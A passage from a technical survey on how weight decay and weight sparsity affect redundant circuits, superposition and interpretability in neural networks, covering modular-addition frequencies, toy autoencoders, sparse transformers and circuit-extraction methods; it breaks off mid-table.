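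Each frequency occupied many neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency, and 44 of those used frequency 14. The attention layer also had duplication. Two of its four heads had almost exactly opposite attention patterns and nearly the same output, so together they only strengthened the signal at all five frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept the embedding small and that training used these heads to compensate.

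Counting nonzero weights does not reveal any of this. A number's position on a circle varies as a wave across all 113 numbers, so weights that use a single frequency are almost all nonzero. They become sparse only after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Apart from a constant scale, the transform is a rotation and leaves the L2 penalty unchanged. An entrywise L1 penalty on the original weights would instead discourage such waves.

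### One frequency per neuron, every frequency in the network

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network has the largest margin for a given weight norm. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong logit, on the input where that gap is smallest. As the penalty coefficient approaches zero, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest margin for its norm.

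Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, trained on all the pairs, in which each neuron squares its weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU. In every such network with the largest margin, each neuron uses only one frequency, but together the neurons use all of them.

The first half of the theorem is the three-factor rule in another form. A neuron has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the output. Its contribution to the average gap between right and wrong answers is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of the three lists at that frequency. For a fixed sum of squared weights, this contribution is largest when all the weight is at a single frequency. A neuron with its weight split equally between two frequencies contributes only 71% as much. To match the single-frequency neuron, its squared norm would have to be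 1.26 times as large, the same ratio as for splitting a three-factor weight in two.

The second half depends on how the proof measures the size of a network. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubes of the neurons' norms. Because each neuron's output also grows with the cube of its norm, splitting a neuron into smaller copies with the same combined output leaves this total unchanged. Under an ordinary L2 penalty, two copies that each produce half the output would have 1.26 times the penalty of the original neuron. The theorem therefore leaves out a pressure towards fewer neurons, and so towards fewer frequencies.

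Splitting a ReLU neuron into copies doesn't increase an ordinary L2 penalty, so this penalty is the natural counterpart of the measure in the proof. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, but Morwani and colleagues trained one with an L2 penalty at p = 71. In most of its neurons, one frequency held roughly 90% of the power in the input weights.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same pattern at p = 23. They used AdamW to train a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all the input pairs. Each neuron had one dominant frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies.

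Their analysis of training explains how each neuron ends up with one frequency. A neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. These grow independently at first, and each grows faster as it gets larger and as the waves in its input and output weights line up. The frequency with the best starting size and alignment soon becomes much larger than the others. In a separate experiment that did produce grokking, weight decay then removed what remained of the other frequencies, and the test loss dropped sharply.

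This also means that full coverage is weak evidence that the penalty favours variety. If each of 512 neurons picked one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance that at least one frequency went unused would be less than one in 10²⁰. One has to calculate the margin to find out whether variety helps the network.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Suppose a network adds a and b modulo 23 and scores each possible answer c by averaging cos(2πk(a + b − c)/23) over the frequencies k it uses. The right answer always scores 1.

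With one frequency, the closest wrong answer is one step away around the circle and scores cos(2π/23), or 0.963, so the margin is only 0.037. The margin is the same for every frequency, because 23 is prime and changing the frequency changes only the order of the same 23 points.

With all 11 frequencies, the cosines for each wrong answer nearly cancel. The cosines of 23 equally spaced angles around a circle add up to zero. One of them is 1 and the other 22 form 11 equal pairs, so taking one cosine from each pair gives a sum of −½. Every wrong answer therefore scores −½ ÷ 11, or −0.045, and the margin is 1.045, which is 28 times the margin of a single frequency with the same total weight.

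Nanda, Chan and colleagues explain the five frequencies in their transformer in the same way. At p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on frequency 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

Theorem D.4 doesn't apply to frequencies, because it requires circuits with identical logits. Two frequencies give the highest logit to the same answer but different logits to the wrong answers. If each frequency has its own weights, dividing a fixed total among n frequencies still multiplies the squared norm by n^(1−2/κ). The table gives the margin at p = 23 after shrinking all the weights to cancel that increase, so every margin is measured at the same squared norm.

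| Frequencies in use | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 4 | κ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Best two, such as 1 and 5 | 0.417 | 0.295 | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| Best three, such as 1, 5 and 8 | 0.644 | 0.372 | 0.215 | 0.072 |
| All 11 | 1.045 | 0.315 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

At κ = 2, splitting weight across frequencies adds nothing to the L2 penalty, and using all 11 frequencies gives by far the largest margin. At κ = 3, three well-chosen frequencies do better than all 11. At κ = 6, two do best, and all 11 do worse than one. Greater depth therefore reduces the number of frequencies worth using, but more than one is still best in all three cases. A single frequency is even less favourable for larger p, since its margin is only about 0.0015 at p = 113.

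This may be why deeper networks, such as the transformers, use a handful of frequencies while wide two-layer networks use all of them. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes equal strengths and no shared weights, and it ignores the random initialisation, which favours some frequencies before the penalty has any effect.

### Accuracy and confidence

Whether the extra frequencies count as redundant depends on whether one measures accuracy or cross-entropy, the usual training loss. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, a network gets an example right as soon as its margin is positive, however small. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so it keeps falling as the margin grows.

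He and colleagues measured the difference with networks whose weights they set by formula. Each had 128 neurons of the same size, and only the number of frequencies varied. At p = 23, guessing at random gives a loss of 3.14.

| Frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

According to He and colleagues' formula for the logits, one frequency is enough to rank the right answer first for every pair, provided the neurons' phases are evenly spread. The other ten are redundant for accuracy, but they make the network more confident. A network that relied on one frequency would need much larger weights to reach the same loss, and weight decay penalises large weights. In this task an L2 penalty can thus favour several similar circuits because their errors differ, not because splitting weight in itself lowers the penalty.

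### Removing frequencies one at a time

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, tested how much a trained recurrent network depends on each frequency. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state. This one was trained with Adam and slight weight decay at p = 113, and it used six frequencies. Other runs used six to eight.

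In the network's output matrix, each frequency had its own pair of singular directions, so Rangamani could delete one frequency without disturbing the rest. Deleting any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. The next table shows the effect of cumulative deletions.

| Frequencies deleted | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 28.3% |
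| 5 | 1 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.885% |

The last figure is what guessing would give, 1 in 113. With one frequency left, a perfect cosine would still have ranked the right answer first every time, but the network's accuracy was only 6.2%, probably because its cosines were imperfect. Rangamani found that the signals feeding the output matrix differed from the ideal waves by between 0.3% and 1.7%. With a single frequency, the right answer leads its nearest neighbours by only about 0.15% of the wave's height, so even small errors can put a neighbour first. Extra frequencies make the network less sensitive to these errors as well as more confident.

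Deleting any one of the six frequencies has little effect on accuracy, so accuracy alone can make each seem unimportant. Nanda, Chan and colleagues measured the loss instead. In their transformer, deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

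## Autoencoders with more features than dimensions

Some networks have to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must share dimensions. In small autoencoders built to study this, weight decay drops rare features that are unrelated to the others, which reduces the overlap between features. It also merges features that usually occur together, which increases the overlap. Both effects occur because the penalty removes directions that contribute little to the data.

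### Two features in one dimension

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very simple one. Its input x is a list of n feature values, most of which are zero in any one example. A matrix W compresses them into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. The network then rebuilds the input using the same weights again:

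x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Researchers call this arrangement tied weights. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer, and b is a list of trained biases.

Suppose two features must fit into one dimension, and each is 1 in a share p of the examples and 0 in the rest. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two choices of the weights W. With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces only the first feature. With W = (1, −1), the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are its positive part and its negative part. If only the first feature is active, the hidden value is 1 and the outputs are (1, 0), and if only the second is active, the hidden value is −1 and the outputs are (0, 1). The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, because the features cancel and the outputs are (0, 0).

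| W | Expected squared error | At p = 0.05 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | p | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2p² | 0.005 | 2 |

The second arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An active feature then produces a false signal, called interference, in the outputs for other features. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference. Without the ReLU, a linear readout of the hidden value could recover only half the variance of each feature.

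Superposition works best when features are sparse, or rarely active, because two features are then seldom active together. When Elhage and colleagues trained the autoencoder on features that were always active, it represented only as many as it had dimensions. As they made the features sparser, it represented more, arranging them first in opposite pairs and later in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss in models of this kind, and these bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

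### Why superposed features are hard to read

In the two-feature example, a hidden value of zero can mean that neither feature is active or that both are. In a larger network, a single dimension may respond to dozens of unrelated features, so its value alone reveals little about which ones are active.

Overlap also makes it hard to list a network's features. When feature directions are perpendicular, a researcher can find one, remove it and continue with the rest, but removing a direction that overlaps others also removes part of them. Elhage and colleagues want a complete list because showing that a network does not contain some harmful computation requires knowing that no feature is missing.

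Features can be hard to read from individual hidden dimensions even when they don't overlap. If two features have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each hidden dimension responds to both features. As in attention layers, the rotation changes neither the outputs nor the L2 penalty, so weight decay does not favour aligning features with single dimensions, whether or not they are in superposition.

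### What the penalty charges for each feature

The norm of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the sum of squared weights as a rough count of the features represented. An L2 penalty is proportional to that sum, so it grows by roughly the same amount with each feature represented.

Tied weights also make the penalty select between features. If a feature has a direction to itself, with squared norm s, the network multiplies the feature by s. This is a two-factor weight whose factors are always equal, because the same numbers compress the feature and rebuild it. An L2 penalty on W is therefore an L1 penalty on s. For a feature that equals 1 in a share p of the examples, and ignoring the bias, training minimises

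p(1 − s)² + (λ/2)s.

The solution is s = 1 − λ/(4p), or zero if p is λ/4 or less. With λ = 0.04, s is 0.9 for a feature active in 10% of examples, 0.5 for one active in 2%, and zero for one active in 1% or fewer.

### Turning superposition up and down

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how much superposition the autoencoder had. They gave it 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Features were active independently, some far more often than others, with an average of one active per example. They tested ten evenly spaced decay coefficients from −1 to 1.

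The positive values are ordinary decay, applied as in AdamW. The negative values are not simply decay in reverse, which would make the weights grow without limit. At each step they change the norm of every feature's direction by

η|γ|(1 − norm),

where γ is the coefficient and η the learning rate. This pulls each norm towards 1 from either side. If η|γ| is 0.01, a norm of 0.5 becomes 0.505 and a norm of 1.5 becomes 1.495.

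After training, most norms were close to 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its norm was above ½. With the weakest decay, the autoencoder represented nearly all 1,000 features, with overlapping directions. The number of represented features fell smoothly as the coefficient rose. Under strong decay, only the most frequent features were left, about as many as there were dimensions. A coefficient near 0.5 came closest to giving each of those features its own perpendicular direction. Larger coefficients also removed features that could have fit without overlap.

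Reducing superposition made the reconstruction worse. If the network reproduces some features perfectly and ignores the rest, its error is 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features (4/3 is the mean square of an active value in this experiment). If each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, ignoring every feature gives an error of 1.33. Keeping the 10 most frequent features reduces it to 0.81, and keeping the top 100 reduces it to 0.41, so ten times as many dimensions only halves the error.

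With nearly all features in superposition, the error comes from interference instead. No arrangement of 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions can keep every overlap below 0.095, and in 10 dimensions the limit is 0.31. The squares of these limits and the measured errors both fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, so going from 10 to 100 dimensions reduces the error about tenfold. At any given number of dimensions, the autoencoders with more superposition had lower errors.

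The experiment is less informative about weak decay than about strong decay. No run used zero decay (the closest coefficients were about −0.11 and 0.11), and negative coefficients push the model to represent every feature. In a larger version with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary decay of 0.1 was enough to bring the number of represented features close to the number of dimensions.

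### Words that occur together

Real features are often correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on word co-occurrence. Each example was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appeared in a passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In these passages, "December" appears far more often when "Christmas" does too.

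They argue that correlated features can share directions at a lower weight norm. Take two features that are always equal:

1. With separate directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network reproduces each feature from its own value. The squared weights add up to 2.
2. With a shared direction, both features have the column (0.71, 0). The hidden value is 0.71(x₁ + x₂), and each output is 0.5(x₁ + x₂). Because x₁ = x₂, both outputs are correct. The squared weights add up to 1.

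Half of each feature's reconstruction now comes from the other feature. This is the same even split as in ridge regression, with both features serving as inputs for each output. For k features that are always equal, the penalty is k if they have separate directions and still 1 if they share one.

The general comparison is between d separate features and m shared directions. Representing d features separately takes a norm of about 1 for each, so the squared weights add up to about d. The alternative is to project the input onto the m directions in which it varies most. The matrix WᵀW then has m eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are zero. The squared weights add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is m. (With tied weights, this sum is also the nuclear norm of WᵀW, so the penalty is the same one that acts on attention products.)

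With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the penalties are about 10,000 and 200. But the solution with the smaller penalty is useful only if 200 patterns of co-occurrence can account for most of the variation in the text. Where they can't, the network does better by using the ReLU to filter out interference, which requires larger weights. The difference between the penalties also shrinks as m grows, and vanishes when m equals d.

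The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. At 200 dimensions, the words' directions formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A decay coefficient of 4 preserved the clusters over a wider range of dimensions than no decay did. The evidence consists of two-dimensional maps of the directions, without a measurement of how tightly they cluster. A coefficient of 4 is also 40 times the usual setting for language models.

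The network's output for "Christmas" shows how sharing between related words and filtering can work together. If "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, interference from other words, such as "December", brings the output closer to 1. If a passage mentions all the months, their contributions nearly cancel. If related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU keep its output near zero.

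### Why decay drops some features and merges others

The formula for a single feature explains why decay removed overlap in the first study and increased it in the second. Suppose two features are each active in 10% of examples, and exactly one of them is active in 2%. The pair has a shared part, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and a difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The same formula applies to each, with its mean square in place of p. The table uses λ = 0.04, so the cut-off is 0.01.

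| Direction | Mean square | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent feature active in 10% of examples | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Independent feature active in 1% of examples | 0.01 | 0 |
| Shared part of the two correlated features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the two correlated features | 0.01 | 0 |
| Difference between two independent features, each active in 10% | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The penalty removes the rare feature and the difference between the correlated features for the same reason. The two correlated features then share a single direction, so both outputs are 0.95 when both features are active and 0.47 when either is active alone.

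Liu and colleagues' data had independent features, so its weakest directions were the rare features. In real text, many of the weakest directions are differences between words that usually appear together. This calculation leaves out interference and biases, and it assumes an L2 penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW. It explains the kind of change that weight decay causes in each study but does not predict its size.

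The disagreement also comes partly from different measures of superposition. Liu and colleagues measure it by how many features the network represents, and weight decay reduces that number. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) looks at networks trained on two or three tasks at once and counts the directions their solutions need. The count was about 6.3 at a decay of 0.3 and 4.3 at 0.5 or more. The paper describes this drop as tighter packing, so by its measure stronger decay increases superposition.

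### What each effect does for a reader

Dropping rare features leaves fewer directions to identify, and directions that don't overlap are easier to separate. The network then no longer responds to the dropped features. That may be acceptable in a model built for research, but a rare feature can matter a great deal when it occurs, and a network that ignores it is simpler partly because it does less. Removing the overlap also doesn't make each dimension meaningful, because the remaining directions can still be rotated.

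Merging has a more mixed effect. Clusters show which features the network treats as related, and a reader can recognise a "winter holidays" cluster more quickly than hundreds of separate directions. But a researcher looking for a direction for "December" alone may not find one. Shi and colleagues note that merging may count as a failure for a method designed to recover separate features.

A word can also fall in a sensible cluster even when the network represents it poorly. When Prieto and colleagues looked only at words whose reconstruction accounted for less than 30% of their variance, the words still formed meaningful clusters. At 200 dimensions, the autoencoder placed medical, astronomical and chemical terms in separate groups, although it could only partially reconstruct many of them. It had learned which other words these terms occur with, but not enough to tell the terms apart reliably.

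Groups of features can also form the same shape for different reasons. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. In modular addition, no two numbers are correlated, and the circle forms because the network's calculation requires it. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the co-occurrences in the data before deciding what caused it.

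### From toy autoencoders to trained models

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes. This is hard to check mainly because a trained network doesn't come with a list of its features. In the toy autoencoder, each column of W belongs to a known input, but in a language model researchers have to estimate the features from the network's activity.

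A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular directions has the same effect. Such a neuron can also arise by chance, even in a network with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can preserve the arrangement.

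The most direct comparison with language models covers only their final layer. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the last hidden layer into token scores, in four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of substantial length, although tokens far outnumbered dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as m^(−0.91), close to the toy model's 1/m. Shi and colleagues note that this analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers, and that a matching exponent doesn't establish that interference causes the loss.

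These language models were in strong superposition without any negative decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss may be responsible, because the network has to lower the scores of unlikely tokens and so needs a direction even for rare ones. Another possible reason is that the toy models undergo far more decay. In the 1,000-feature experiment, a coefficient of 0.5 would have shrunk a weight with no gradient to almost nothing. In the earlier example of a language model trained for 100,000 steps with λ = 0.1, such a weight keeps 22% of its size. Decay that removes rare features from a toy autoencoder may therefore leave them in a language model.

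The evidence for merging is also incomplete. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with weight decay, to report which words had appeared so far in a text, and found clusters and a circle of months in it too. They didn't train a matching transformer without decay, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

Other penalties act on superposition more directly. An L1 penalty on the hidden layer's activations depends on the choice of axes, so it can favour features that line up with single dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used this penalty to remove superposition from their toy models, but the loss rose. They expected a large drop in performance in language models, where many features are very rare. Weight-sparse training involves a similar trade-off.

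## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Developers can directly limit the number of nonzero weights in a transformer instead of relying on weight decay. This limit, called an L0 constraint, discourages redundancy because every extra copy of a connection uses up one of the allowed weights. Transformers trained this way have much smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But they need far more computing power, some redundancy remains, and a small circuit doesn't always accurately describe what the model does.

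### How the limit works during training

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a width of 2,048. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW updates every weight, with a decay coefficient of 0.1.
2. In each matrix, the training program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.

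Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, then imposes one that tightens steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so fewer neurons stop working altogether. The models also set about three-quarters of their activations to zero at several points in each layer.

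A weight set to zero still receives a gradient at the next step. It becomes nonzero again if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the program would otherwise keep. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the count of nonzero weights, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

### Why the limit stops weight from spreading

Without the limit on nonzero weights, decay would tend to spread weight in these models. AdamW can settle where an L2 penalty with coefficient λε would, as in the models of Kobayashi and colleagues. Gao and colleagues set Adam's small constant ε unusually high, at 0.1, which makes that coefficient 0.01.

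Suppose the target is x + 0.2z, where x and z are unrelated and each has variance one. The inputs are two copies of x and one of z. The table shows the weights that minimise half the mean squared error plus an L2 penalty with λ = 0.01, under three limits.

| Nonzero weights allowed | Weights on the copies of x | Weight on z | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 and 0 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.99 and 0 | 0.198 | 0.0051 |
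| 3 | 0.498 and 0.498 | 0.198 | 0.0027 |

When the limit rises from one to two, putting the extra weight on z lowers the total by 0.0198, while putting it on the second copy of x would lower it by only 0.0025. In general, z is the better choice if its coefficient in the target is above √(λ/(2 + λ)), about 0.07 here. With three weights allowed, the third has no better use than the second copy of x, so the L2 penalty spreads the weight for x across both copies again. The limit therefore prevents spreading only when there are more useful connections than allowed weights.

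Training may not find the best solution, because the largest weights aren't always the most useful. If the model starts with all three weights and the limit falls to two, the program sets the weight on z to zero, since 0.198 is smaller than 0.498, and keeps both copies of x. It then resets the weight on z to zero after every step unless a single update takes that weight above 0.498. Larger steps make this more likely, which may be one reason sparser models needed higher learning rates. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different patterns of nonzero weights more efficiently.

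The limit also discourages some forms of redundancy that don't affect an L2 penalty. Splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies can leave the L2 penalty unchanged, but it doubles the number of nonzero weights. A 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in every position has the same nuclear norm as one with a single entry of 1, but it has four nonzero weights instead of one.

The effect of the decay itself is less clear. Gao and colleagues also tried decay coefficients of 0.03 and 0.3, but they compared only the models' losses, not the size of their circuits, and they did not train a model without decay.

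### Measuring circuits on 20 tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to continue a loop with "in" if the loop began with "for" and with a colon if it began with "while". In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one of the model's main channels. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training text. They then trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low, until they had the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

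A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models held across a range of target losses. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary by this test, as well as sufficient.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

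### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. One sparse model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The token embeddings record single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
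2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

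The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In a dense model with a width of 2,048, one feed-forward neuron has 4,096 input and output weights in total. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers can eventually find circuits like this one from the weights alone, without first choosing a task.

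They also worked out how a model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If so, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. This happened in both the full model and dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is better evidence of understanding a model than finding a circuit with few edges.

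These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of work on each. In harder tasks, they found concepts still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They treat circuit size only as a proxy for how well a person can understand the model.

### Redundancy that the limit leaves behind

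The bracket circuit still contained redundancy. Two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same estimate of nesting depth to the same channel, with the later layer amplifying the earlier one. Gao and colleagues removed the later layer's contribution by hand and scaled up the earlier one to compensate, so their final circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than the one the model learned.

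To check that the two signals were redundant, they replaced the later layer's signal with a multiple of the earlier one plus a constant. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal, so the later layer added little information of its own. They warn that merging nodes this way can hide superposition if the nodes carry different information.

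This duplication may have persisted because the limit on nonzero weights applies to each matrix separately. Removing a copy from a later layer would make room for other nonzero weights in that layer, but not in the earlier one.

### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

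Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the right word more than 95% of the time. The genuine task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Switching off chosen nodes can therefore create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

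Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also produce the right pronoun by using the gender opposite to the second name's. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability close to zero, so they relied on the shortcut instead of the model's own method.

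Pruning can also hide redundancy. Suppose many nodes each push the output slightly towards the right answer. Deleting most of them leaves a weak signal, but the model's final normalisation step scales it up, so the few remaining nodes can appear to be sufficient on their own. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss became much larger.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have been more faithful. The comparison of sparse and dense circuits still needs to be repeated with a stricter test of whether a circuit does what the full model does.

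### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights in the full model, without pruning it. They scored each written rule by deleting the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. For a rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded rules that were true almost everywhere.

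The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. To pass the strict test, a weight's average score on ten fresh samples of text must be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

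The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The strict rates are the safest to use. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models depended on the text sample used for the check.

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the strict test. The dense models had few such weights, as we would expect if many weights share each function, because deleting one of ten copies has little effect. The test is therefore poorly suited to redundant weights, whose individual effects may be too small to measure even when their combined function is simple.

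One neuron in the sparse code model responded to numbers and had nine nonzero input weights. The rules assigned these weights to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits, rather than treating them as nine ways of detecting the same thing. Some of the nine had effects too small to score reliably.

Most of the rules refer only to one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that depends on a longer stretch of text would fail the test even if a person could explain it. The percentages therefore understate how many weights have a simple explanation. However, a weight that passes is still only partly understood, because the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

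### The cost of training sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros prevent. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also leaves many neurons inactive, and each step still computes gradients for all the weights, including the zeros.

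OpenAI suggests getting around this problem with more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing models. Gao and colleagues made a start on extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, and maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

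### Splitting existing weights into sparse parts

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained dense model instead of training a separate sparse one. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each inner dimension of the product becomes a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then rank these units by their effect on a task and switch them off one at a time.

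Many pairs of factors have almost the same product. Rotating the inner dimensions changes neither the product nor an L2 penalty on the factors. But it usually makes sparse factors dense, so the limit on nonzero entries favours some pairs over others. The fitting procedure adjusts A with B fixed and then B with A fixed, each time keeping only the largest entries.

Yan and colleagues normally fit AB to the outputs that W produces on a small sample of text, not to W itself. This lets AB replace several redundant inputs with one. If W puts a weight of 0.1 on each of ten identical copies of a signal, a decomposition fitted to the outputs can put a weight of 1 on a single copy and produce the same result. A decomposition fitted to the weights, if it could use only one copy, would keep the weight of 0.1 and lose nine-tenths of the signal. In GPT-2, fitting to the weights gave a closer match to W,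 but fitting to the outputs gave a lower loss when few nonzero entries were allowed.

A decomposition fitted to the outputs can therefore remove redundancy that the original model has. The result is easier to read and behaves like the original as long as the copies match. But it doesn't show that the original used all ten copies, and it could behave differently on inputs where they don't match.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2, in Qwen2.5 models and in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. At the same loss, their circuits had fewer connections than those from two other methods that train replacement parts. Exact but dense factorisations of W, including its singular value decomposition, needed more connections than the sparse factors to preserve the same behaviour, so a few important directions aren't enough to give a circuit few weights.

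They then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start.

| Method | Text used (million tokens) | Nonzero weights (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
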